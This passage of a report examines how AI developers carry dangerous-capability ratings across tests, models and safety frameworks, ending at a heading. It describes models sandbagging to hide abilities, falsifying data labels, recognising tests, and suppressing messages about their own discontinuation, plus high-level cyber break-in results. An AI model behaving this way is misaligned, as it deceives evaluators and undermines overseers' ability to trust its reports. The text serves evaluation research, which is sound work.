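| Trying different prompts | Could not separate the groups, since some honest models improved more than Cedar |
| Probes that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity | Gave the right signal for Cedar, but double negatives caused false alarms |
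| Training on one correct solution from the same test | Brought out the hidden ability of both sandbagging models, but also raised some honest models' scores |
| Training on a solution from a different test | Worked on Cedar's broad sandbagging but not on selective sandbagging like Oak's |
| Training the model not to refuse | Brought out no hidden ability |

The blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking challenge. The researchers did this training after the game, and Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Giving Oak the password raised its score by only 13 points, so the training had probably taught Oak something new as well as removing the sandbagging. A large gain after training doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything, since one honest model gained 10 points on a science test after the same kind of training.

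When a single example brings out an ability, a developer who wants to know what the model can do should count it, whether the model had been hiding the ability or merely needed the example. The difference matters more for catching a dishonest model than for rating capability.

Training Oak on a harmless test did not bring out the ability it was hiding in the hacking test, so strong elicitation in a low-risk setting does not guarantee strong elicitation in a high-risk one. Evaluators may need a correct solution to the dangerous task itself, which they may not have for the most dangerous tasks.

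The games are good evidence that a trained sandbagger can fool skilled evaluators. They don't give a general detection rate, because one blue team examined only a few models. Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from models with passwords than from models that hide them for reasons of their own. But a model that reasons about its plan in writing may be easier to catch.

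Developers could also cause sandbagging by accident. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a developer who tries to remove a dangerous ability but only suppresses it. Another developer might train a model not to refuse, and the model might learn to give poor answers instead of refusing openly. In either case, the model would underperform on tests of dangerous abilities without any goal of its own.

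### Models that underperform without instructions

The evidence that models sandbag without instructions or special training is weaker. Cacioli cites 2024 work by Meinke and colleagues in which some leading models schemed spontaneously, including by strategically underperforming. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) cites another 2024 experiment, in which a model concealed its capabilities without being told to. These cases show that unprompted sandbagging can happen in an artificial scenario, but not how often it happens when developers test new models. *Propensity Inference* also notes that critics have called this kind of research anecdotal and said that it lacks proper control conditions.

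Haroen and colleagues looked for models that would hide their behaviour unprompted before they turned to instructed ones. They put 13 open-weight models in scenarios where the model faced restrictions or shutdown, or its developer faced a threat, and the model could avoid this by misbehaving. None reliably behaved well just because it suspected a test. The models usually either declined, citing honesty, or misbehaved despite knowing they were being evaluated. This is mildly reassuring, but the scenarios tested only misconduct, and a model that doesn't conceal it might still conceal an ability.

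Some recent models do give false results unprompted. The outside evaluator Apollo Research gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, and OpenAI's system card reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Like sandbagging, this is deliberately wrong work, but it isn't sandbagging because the models were not hiding an ability. The two rates differ by a factor of about 200, so a propensity measured in one model may be a very poor guide to its successor.

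Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. Its reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at one high level of reasoning effort, and in 50.6% at the maximum level. The rate was only 9.6% when OpenAI replayed ordinary coding tasks by its employees. Models can apparently often tell a safety test from everyday work, which they would need to do to sandbag only on safety tests.

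A low rate of such remarks would not rule out sandbagging either. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six measures of whether open models recognise tests, and found that the measures were barely correlated. They formed three loosely related groups, based on the model's behaviour, its internal activity, and its sensitivity to wording about safety. A model might therefore rarely mention being tested and still answer differently when a question sounds dangerous.

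### How surroundings change behaviour

Sandbagging is one example of a model acting differently because its surroundings have changed. Järviniemi and colleagues studied such changes in behavior in 23 models and 11 simulated workplaces. Each workplace gave the model a chance to do something people would disapprove of. For example, a model that sorted messages for a chief executive could suppress one that recommended discontinuing the model.

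The researchers varied twelve features of the surroundings independently. They called six of them strategic, because these would matter to an agent with goals of its own. Examples are whether the model faces replacement and whether people will review its actions. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions about how independently to act. From 628,653 samples they estimated the effect of each feature with the formula

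p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c₁ + … + c₁₂)),

where p is the chance that the model does the disapproved thing, b is a starting level for that model and workplace, and each c is the effect of one feature. The formula has the same shape as the one CAISI uses for ability and difficulty. An effect of about 0.7 doubles the odds, which would turn a 1% chance into 2%, or a 33% chance into 50%.

Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal amounts of the behaviour. Giving the model a goal and putting its goals in conflict with those of the people around it had two of the largest effects. In 92% of the cases where these two features clearly affected a model, they made disapproved actions more likely. Human review had smaller and less consistent effects.

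It also made little difference whether the disapproved action would achieve anything. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models were not choosing mainly by consequences, although the cues about consequences were often subtle. If they are right, these models were not much like Dyer and colleagues' calculating agent. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and later models may behave differently.

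Some effects changed direction between developers. For example, adding more irrelevant text made disapproved actions more common in Anthropic's models but less common in Meta's. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a change of setting will affect a new model the way it affected another company's earlier model.

All of these findings come from workplaces that the researchers had adjusted until disapproved behaviour appeared, and the Claude 4.5 models often recognised that they were being tested. The study did not measure capability in any of these workplaces, but it gives evaluators a reason to treat propensity separately from capability when they transfer findings, because propensity can change with a model's instructions.

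### What a failed test is worth when some models hide

The invented population of 1,000 models can show how much sandbagging matters for a rating. In it, 590 models had the easier ability, and 190 of those, or 32%, also had the harder one. Suppose that all 590 have shown the easier ability and now take a test for the harder one. Models with the harder ability pass 90% of the time if they try, and the others pass 2% of the time, for example because they saw some answers in training.

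If every model tries, 19 of the 190 capable models fail, and so do 392 of the 400 others. A model that fails then has a 19/411 chance of having the ability, or about 5%, down from 32% before the test. That might be low enough to rule out the ability if the possible harm is small.

Now suppose that half of the capable models hide their ability and always fail. About 105 capable models then fail, 95 because they hide their ability and about 10 despite trying. The chance that a failing model has the ability is now about 21% (105/497).

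| Situation | Capable models that fail | Other models that fail | Chance that a model that failed has the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capable model hides | 19 | 392 | 5% |
| Half hide, and training reveals nine in ten of those | 28 | 392 | 7% |
| Half hide | 105 | 392 | 21% |
| All hide | 190 | 392 | 33% |

The second row assumes that evaluators train every model on a correct solution, as in the auditing games, and that this does not help models without the ability. Under these assumptions, the probability returns almost to what it would be if no model hid its ability. When all capable models hide their ability, the developer learns practically nothing from the failure.

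Hiding weakens the evidence from a failure much more than the evidence from a success. A model that passes the harder test has a 96% chance of having the ability if no models hide it, and a 91% chance if half of the capable models do. Downward transfer therefore remains about as reliable as it was without hiding.

The earlier success on the easier task also matters more when models hide their abilities. A developer who ignored it would start from 20%, the share of all 1,000 models that have the harder ability. If half of those capable models hide it, a failure would lower the developer's estimate to about 12%, when the risk is 21%. The asymmetric rule does not require this mistake, but a developer whose calculation includes only what the rule lets them assume would leave out the easier success.

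The contrast is most informative when the two tests need the same skill. Suppose a model breaks into a well-defended practice network and then fails against a copy that the evaluators have labelled as a power company's. The copy is no harder to break into, so the label is a more likely cause of the failure than a lack of ability. The rule would forbid the transfer because the power company is the higher-risk setting, and would therefore exclude the finding that best reflects what the model can do.

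## How frontier safety frameworks carry ratings across settings

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, where it sets thresholds, and what safeguards it applies when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each have a framework. None of the four states the asymmetric rule, but all of them carry ratings from one setting to another, often in a footnote or a clause about something else, and some of these provisions directly contradict the rule.

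In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it plans to revise its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dates from April 2025. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, dates from April 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version in December. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is in its second version.

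| Developer | Domains | Levels that call for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High and Critical |
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | One threshold for each |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Tracked Capability Levels and, above them, Critical Capability Levels |
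| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control | High and critical |

Developers can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the company's public summary of how it follows the Code.

### From a higher level to a lower one

A Critical rating includes a High one in some domains but not others. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rates a model High if it automates either the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws or whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A Critical model does harder versions of these tasks, such as finding unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems without human help, so it also meets the definition of High, or very nearly does.

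In biology, the two levels involve different users. A High model helps a novice make a known biological or chemical threat, while a Critical model can enable an expert to develop a dangerous new one. A model that meets the Critical definition therefore doesn't necessarily meet the High one. It could give an expert the missing idea but be of little use to a novice who, like many participants in the Cambridge laboratory trial, doesn't know what to ask.

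OpenAI can leave the question open because its safeguards are cumulative. A High model needs them before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI has committed to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. Anthropic similarly promises that models that could replace the rare experts needed to design a novel weapon will have protections at least as strong as those for known weapons. Both developers give a model with the greater capability at least the protection required for the lesser one, without having to show that the model also has the lesser capability.

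Google's two levels for AI research are defined so that a model could reach the higher one without reaching the lower one. A model reaches the lower level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" with a substantial effect on progress. It reaches the higher level when it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. A newly trained model might be able to do that before anyone had used it for research. Google has no provision for this case, but the omission would probably make little difference, since the recommended security is stricter for the higher level.

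Meta uses yet another definition of "critical". A model is critical if, for example, its release would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk under the planned form of release. Two models with identical abilities could therefore get different ratings because Meta planned to release them differently. We cannot infer a model's capabilities from such a rating without knowing the release plan.

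### From one domain to another

OpenAI and Google set separate thresholds for each domain, and neither has a provision for inferring a biology rating from a cyber finding. That is sensible, given how large the errors are when evaluators predict one benchmark from another. But the domains share safeguards, so a high cyber rating is a reason to trust a model's other ratings less. OpenAI points out that a model with strong hacking skills that can also act alone for long periods might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, which would compromise its ability to track all the other risks.

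Meta rates a model high-risk if its release could substantially contribute to any one of the listed threat scenarios. A model that is dangerous only in cybersecurity therefore gets tighter security for all its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), but Meta does not infer that the model is also dangerous in biology. Securing all the weights makes sense because anyone who steals them gets every ability at once.

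Anthropic's threshold for automated research involves a bolder inference. The threshold concerns AI systems that could do the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because that field probably suits the strengths of current systems. If AI research is the easiest of these fields for a model, then a model that cannot automate it cannot automate the others. This inference is the contrapositive of downward transfer. It depends on the assumed order of difficulty, which could be wrong for a model trained mainly for chemistry or robotics.

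A model's success in AI research would not show that it could automate energy research. Anthropic still recommends that the whole industry respond to such success with very strong protections against misuse in general, because faster AI research could bring on all the other threats very quickly. The recommendation is based on what later models might be able to do, not on a correlation among a single model's abilities.

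A model reaches Google's exploratory threshold for manipulation if it substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts". In Google DeepMind's own experiments, Gemini 3 Pro had a large advantage over static cards in finance and almost none in health. With results like those, the rating would depend on whether one context is enough, which Google does not specify.

### From general ability to a particular hazard

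Hazard tests are expensive, so developers use general ability to decide when to run them. Google gives every new frontier model a full assessment before its first external release, except for some low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. For a later version of the model, it first looks at characteristics such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. It repeats the full assessment only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or is materially better, and only if Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Between full assessments, it may run lighter versions of the hazard tests.

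Meta starts examining cyber risks once a model reaches a certain level of coding ability. METR's (2025) template for safety frameworks, drawn mainly from the EU Code, lets a developer postpone hazard tests while a model's general scores are low.

These provisions treat a model's poor or mediocre results on general tasks as evidence that it would perform similarly on dangerous ones. The benchmark studies support this inference for models far below a threshold, but much less for models near one or with unusual training.

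Google allows for some of this error by setting alert thresholds below the Critical levels, so that a model should reach an alert threshold before it could reach a Critical level between two assessments. If progress is faster than expected, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold. It may also update the threshold when a model has reached it but still seems far from the Critical level. That can be a reasonable correction if the threshold was badly placed, but it also means that Google sets the threshold, responds when a model reaches it, and decides whether to change it.

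### From easy tests to hard ones

Meta's cyber tests are the closest any of the four frameworks comes to an explicit rule about transfer between easier and harder settings. Evaluators start with simple challenges, where the model attacks a single target with minimal defences. They measure how often the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, and the next step depends on whether that rate reaches 75% in any category of challenge.

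If it does not, Meta rates the model at the lowest level, "moderate or lower", without requiring a realistic test. If it does, the evaluators move on to realistic challenges, such as breaking into a network of many machines without setting off its alarms. Until those tests are complete, the model is provisionally rated high and Meta does not go ahead with the planned release. For example, a single complete success in ten attempts against one of the large simulated corporate networks would make the high rating final.

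The provisional rating is an upward transfer, which the asymmetric rule forbids. Meta assumes the worse case after a model succeeds on easy tasks, then uses harder tests to correct the assumption. This somewhat delays models that turn out to be harmless. Many models will face that delay because the 75% threshold is easier to meet than it looks. If every attempt at a challenge has the same chance of success, a model that succeeds only 13% of the time has a 75% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

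Meta's treatment of failure is more open to doubt because it depends on good elicitation. GPT-4 Turbo's improvement on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark Meta built, suggests that new scaffolding alone could move a model past the 75% threshold.

There may also be more than one way to do the harder task. Meta lists sending highly targeted deceptive emails at massive scale among the abilities that could enable a catastrophic attack. A model could be excellent at this and poor at exploiting software. The simple challenges Meta describes involve breaking into a machine or solving a self-contained puzzle, so such a model might fail them all and get the lowest rating for a scenario it could contribute to. Meta's separate tests for large-scale fraud might catch the problem, but they have a different purpose.

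### From the test to the conditions of use

OpenAI tries to test a model as a capable attacker would use it. It tests a version that rarely refuses, with the highest settings and the best available scaffolding. If it plans to release the weights, it may also fine-tune the model, because an attacker could. It treats the result of any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model might do in real use. Meta uses similar methods but describes its assessments as capturing an upper bound of the risk.

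Barnett and Thiergart's argument about upper bounds favours OpenAI's wording. Meta's wording is reasonable as an aim, but as a description of a finished test it would justify more confidence in a failure than the test can support.

Google considers AI research an exception. Attackers may work much harder to draw out a model's knowledge of weapons than Google does in its tests. But Google does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research with its models, so it can use its own progress as evidence. Barnett and Thiergart's condition for learning from a failure is at least plausibly met for AI research.

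Neither OpenAI nor Meta lets an assessment carry over automatically from a hosted model to a downloadable one. OpenAI says that releasing a model's weights, or newly letting customers fine-tune it, can make its earlier reports inapplicable. Meta updates its published report when a closed model becomes an open one. One of Meta's scenarios for loss of control is that a model's performance in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour after release.

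### From one model to another

Developers release new versions far more often than they can run full assessments, so a rating frequently passes from one model to the next. OpenAI deals with this in a footnote. If it has determined that a model does not cross the High threshold, versions that it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from that model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. (To distil a model is to train a smaller one on its outputs.)

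Meta presumes that a modified model has the same rating as the original and keeps the modified model under at least equivalent safeguards. This applies to modifications that increase dangerous capabilities, as long as they are not "material". The presumption is cautious when the original is rated high, but it lets a more capable version of a model with the lowest rating keep that rating without a new assessment.

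Meta also compares each new model with a reference class of similar models, its own and other companies', to anticipate its capabilities and which tests it will need. Like predicting a model's score from a sample of earlier models, this is less reliable when the new model is unlike those it is compared with.

The EU Code has the most detailed provision. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already fully assessed and found acceptable. To do so, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, or only negligibly higher, on relevant light-weight benchmarks. There must also be no known difference in how the two models are built, what they can do or how they behave that is likely to raise the risk. If the model qualifies,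 the developer can skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise expects.

This can be unsafe because real models have uneven profiles that don't fit a Guttman scale. A model with a lower general score can still be stronger in software, as Claude Fable 5.1 is compared with GPT-6 Astra. The Code guards against this by requiring the new model to score no higher on any relevant benchmark, which works if the benchmarks cover the dangerous ability.

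Inherited ratings can also spread mistakes. If evaluators rate a model below a threshold because it sandbagged on a test and failed, every version made from it would start with the same mistaken rating. Comparing a new version with the original might not reveal the error, since the new version could have learned to underperform in the same way.

Developers also transfer findings about propensity between models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses experience with earlier Anthropic models as one argument that its current models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. Anthropic lists as a limitation of that analysis that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. This limitation is serious, given how much the rate of falsified data changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

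### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, the first time it had applied them. Unlike with earlier models, it could not rule out that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established that the model did. The safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and stronger security for the weights. Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve these protections.

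In August 2025, OpenAI similarly treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In July 2026, it treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in two domains, one of them cybersecurity, which meant that nobody could avoid the safeguards by choosing a different model in the family. A month later, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to the next level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra.

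The *Preparedness Framework* does not require OpenAI to treat a model as crossing a threshold whenever it cannot rule that out. Instead, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the evidence, makes a "holistic judgment". The later *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached", even without direct evidence. It gives these past decisions as an example of a safety margin, but does not commit OpenAI to deciding the same way in future.

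In Google's framework, a model reaches the Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness when Google "cannot rule out" that the model, without further safeguards, would significantly undermine human control. The evaluators' doubt is therefore enough to place a model at this level, and better evidence could remove it even if the model had not changed.

A rating of this kind is a precautionary default, so it is a poor basis for further inferences. We can't conclude from GPT-5's High rating in biology that GPT-5 could help a novice. If we used official ratings instead of test results to estimate how reliable downward transfer is, we would count some abilities that nobody had observed.

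Anthropic has based a determination partly on models that do not exist yet. Its threshold for automated AI research is met if, among other conditions, the company observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would otherwise see. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic amended its share prospectus to state that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, stated that this model had not met it, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card covers a single model while the prospectus covers where the company's research is going. Companies need forecasts of this kind to start work on safeguards that take months to build.

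### How close the frameworks come to the asymmetric rule

The downward half of the rule resembles the cumulative safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, though those are instructions about protection, not claims about what a model can do. The upward half closely resembles OpenAI's description of its cheaper tests, some of which can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, "but passing them does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached."

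That sentence forbids upward transfer as a conclusion about the model. OpenAI still allows it in the rating, by treating a model as over the threshold when the capability can't be ruled out. The two are compatible because a developer can protect against a capability without believing that the model has it. Meta also does this, using a fixed procedure to set a provisional rating. The asymmetric rule can leave the rating blank because it doesn't separate what a developer should believe from what it should enter as the rating.

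The frameworks rely most on inferring that a model lacks a dangerous ability from a poor result on a less intensive test, and the rule does not cover this inference. If a model stays below the level that OpenAI has set in advance for its automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is not High and recommend no further action. On similar reasoning, Meta stops after the simple challenges, and Google may skip a full reassessment. Weak elicitation makes the inference less reliable.

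OpenAI has at least considered what to do when a model performs poorly on purpose. It lists this sandbagging among the capabilities it is still learning to measure, and suggests that evaluators could either find an elicitation method that overcomes it or use a conservative upper bound based on results where the model did not sandbag. The second option would let a success in a harmless setting count towards a rating in a dangerous one, which the asymmetric rule would prevent.

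### Criticisms and replies

Critics most often complain that the standards are too vague to check. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called OpenAI's High standard for safeguards "super vague" and found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. The same complaint applies to ratings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe in words how sure they need to be, so an outsider can't tell whether they would rule out an ability if there were a 5% chance that the model had it, or a 20% chance.

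The developers largely accept that judgment is involved. Google writes that its assessments will often include some subjective analysis because the science is still young. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its current policy therefore calls for a strong argument that the risk is low, whereas earlier versions tied thresholds to fixed safety levels. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It proposes that third parties decide which arguments are adequate, ideally through regulation, and in the meantime it aims to have outside experts review its own risk reports.

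That reply is honest, but it gives up the advantage of a published threshold. Meta's 75% line may be in the wrong place, and anyone can say so because Meta has published it. An argument that a capability is absent can account for sandbagging, uneven capability profiles and weak elicitation better than a fixed score can, but outsiders can judge the argument only if they see the evidence and know how strong that evidence had to be.

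Another weakness is that safeguards can depend on what competitors do. When Google decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, it may consider whether similarly capable models with few protections are already public, since its own release would then add little risk. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, provided that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI acknowledges it publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic defends its refusal to commit unconditionally by arguing that if careful developers pause alone, the ones with the weakest protections set the pace.

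This defence has some merit, because holding back a model does little good if an equally dangerous one can already be downloaded. But it makes a company's safeguards depend on its assessment of somebody else's model. To conclude that a rival's model is equally dangerous, the company has to transfer findings across developers, usually with less knowledge of the training and less control over elicitation than it has for its own models. If it overestimates how dangerous the rival's model is, it will lower its own safeguards without good reason.

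## How GPT-6 Astra received three different ratings

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its system card on September 3, 2026. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. The card gives enough scores and reasoning to trace each rating back to its tests.

High and Critical mean something different in each domain, so the three ratings don't show that Astra is better at hacking than at biology. Comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, is more informative. On Sandbox Bench, an internal test of breaking into software like that used in OpenAI's own systems, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded against one of 22 targets and Astra against ten. On a test of predicting how well altered virus shells assemble, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529 and Astra 0.528. A developer who inferred from the large gain in hacking that biology had improved similarly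 would have been wrong about that test and most of the other biology tests.

### Written tests of laboratory knowledge

The High level in biology concerns help for novices. OpenAI assumes that their main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, so it tests whether models can solve practical problems in writing. It used four tests:

- **Virology troubleshooting** has 322 questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The model scores only if it picks every true statement and no false one.
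- **ProtocolQA Open-Ended** has 108 questions about published procedures into which someone has introduced a serious mistake.
- **Tacit knowledge** has 60 multiple-choice questions meant to be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience.
- **TroubleshootingBench** has 156 questions about unpublished procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work.

For the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI set the threshold at the score that the experts' most common answers would get. For the other tests, it used roughly the score that only one expert in five would beat.

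| Test | Threshold | Refusals counted as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 60.2% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.36% | 43.1% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 86.4% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 57.0% | 63.46% |

OpenAI reports two sets of scores, one counting refusals as failures and the other counting them as successes. If every refused question originally scored zero, readers can use these two sets to calculate the scores with refusals left out.

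### Why OpenAI counted refusals as successes

Astra may be able to answer questions it refuses, so OpenAI counts refusals as successes and treats the resulting score as a conservative upper bound.

This decided the result of the tacit knowledge test. Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right, and the adjustment added 16 more. It needed 48 to reach the threshold, so without the adjustment it would have had to answer ten of those 16 correctly. Random guessing would have produced about four correct answers. On the other three tests, Astra was on the same side of the threshold with or without the adjustment.

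SecureBio excludes refused questions from a model's score. By that method, Astra would also pass the tacit knowledge test, with 86.4%, if the refused questions were no harder than the rest. Counting refusals as successes doesn't require that assumption, so it is safer for a developer who wants to avoid missing a dangerous capability.

But the adjustment also makes models hard to compare. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's scores to safety training rather than greater ability. The adjustment also doesn't correct for deliberate wrong answers, which Astra can give when told to underperform, so the supposed upper bound could be too low.

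### From written tests to a High rating

Astra passed three of the four tests when refusals were counted as successes, and OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI describes this as a precaution and says that laboratory studies could change its conclusion. It may retire two of the three tests that Astra passed, because models now do so well that the tests may no longer distinguish between them.

Astra's High rating depends on an upward transfer from answering written questions to helping a novice in a laboratory. In the Cambridge trial, that inference would have overestimated how much AI helped. The asymmetric rule would therefore have left that rating blank. A blank would have fairly summarized the evidence, but a developer who required safeguards only for models rated High would then have had no reason to apply them.

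Downward transfer did not work well on these tests either. ProtocolQA seems to be the easier test for people, since the 80th-percentile expert scored 54% on it and 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. A developer who ranked the tests this way would have expected a model that passed TroubleshootingBench to pass ProtocolQA too. Astra passed TroubleshootingBench but failed ProtocolQA, where its score was also lower. The ranking is uncertain, because OpenAI tested only 19 experts on ProtocolQA and 12 on TroubleshootingBench, and the two groups may have differed in ability. But the smaller models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also scored slightly higher on TroubleshootingBench.

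### Why biology stayed below Critical

A model reaches the Critical level if it can help experts with new threats or carry out the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI currently uses four tests for this level. In each, the model must predict laboratory results it has not seen.

| What the model predicts | Threshold | Astra | Helpful-only Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 | not reported | 0.529 |
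| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| How a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 | 11.35 |

Models refuse many questions in this area, so evaluators would learn little about their ability by counting refusals as successes. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score. OpenAI therefore also tested a helpful-only version of Astra. It did slightly better than the ordinary model on two tests and slightly worse on one, so refusals probably explain little of Astra's low scores.

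No score reached its threshold, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical. OpenAI ruled out the rating based on failures, so a developer who had only the asymmetric rule would have left this rating blank as well.

The rule-out is plausible, since only the first score came close to its threshold. But the thresholds are preliminary. OpenAI says they are difficult to set and based them partly on expert opinion, including a survey of 14 outside experts for three of the tests. The tests also cover only biological design, while OpenAI and its advisers have identified four other bottlenecks: coming up with the idea, laboratory help, operational help and laboratory automation. Weakness in design rules out the threat only if an expert can't get past that obstacle another way. An expert using specialised software for design might still benefit from Astra's help with everything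 else.

SecureBio's tests of Astra before its release also gave mixed results. Astra scored 57.8% on the virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. On World-Class Biology, a test of highly specialised knowledge, it scored 61.6%, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%. The clearest gain was in longer tasks. When SecureBio asked the models to rebuild published AI tools for biology, the helpful-only Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's prediction tests might miss some of that improvement.

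Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test that OpenAI is retiring, and the drop is hard to explain. The test asks a model to identify which of five candidate proteins binds to a target. Sol scored 7.6%, while Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%. OpenAI is retiring the test partly because some unfinished versions of the model worked out from a variable's name that only one candidate was correct. That leak could have raised scores, but it does not explain why Astra's fell to zero. All three scores were far below the old threshold of 30%, so the drop did not affect the rating. Still, evaluators should investigate when a newer model suddenly does worse on a dangerous-capability test.

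### How the cybersecurity rating became Critical

OpenAI reached the Critical rating in two steps. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. At the same time, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold.

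The asymmetric rule would have mattered mainly during those 25 days. Under it, strong results on easier tasks are not a reason to treat a model as Critical, so OpenAI would have needed another reason to tighten security. By September, OpenAI had seen Astra succeed against hardened targets, and the rule would not have prevented a Critical rating.

A model can reach the threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

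Benchmarks alone would have been weak evidence that Astra could do either. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. According to the blogger Simon Willison, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. But OpenAI suspected that Astra had memorized some old flaws during training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead.

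OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra's best success rate on it was 31.5%. Memory may not explain the whole drop from 100%, because the original benchmark gives partial credit and combines five attempts at each flaw. If Astra had a 31.5% chance of success on each attempt at every flaw, it would succeed at least once in five attempts 85% of the time. During the new test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

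### The browser test

The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a real product and told it to find a way to break into it. The experts supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra could search the web and divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself.

In the browser test, Astra succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that it had attacked a build that lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an account with limited privileges.

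Under the asymmetric rule, evaluators could not have assumed after the first 29 hours that Astra could break into the official release. They would have had to run another test, as OpenAI did. The upward transfer turned out to be correct, and checking it took less time than the first attack. Checking won't always be this quick. Astra already had a working attack and a copy of the harder target to use it on, whereas the next step up from a written biology test may be a laboratory trial that takes a year.

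Evaluators also have to know which setting their finding came from. If the experts had not looked closely at the build, they would have recorded a success against a fully protected browser, which would have counted under the rule as direct evidence about the high-risk setting.

The definition of Critical requires a model to work without human intervention, but a person told Astra to try again on the official release. This seems a minor objection to a Critical rating, because the experts gave Astra no technical help. OpenAI also says that the operating system Astra broke into was already in a hardened configuration.

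### Why Irregular's results looked different

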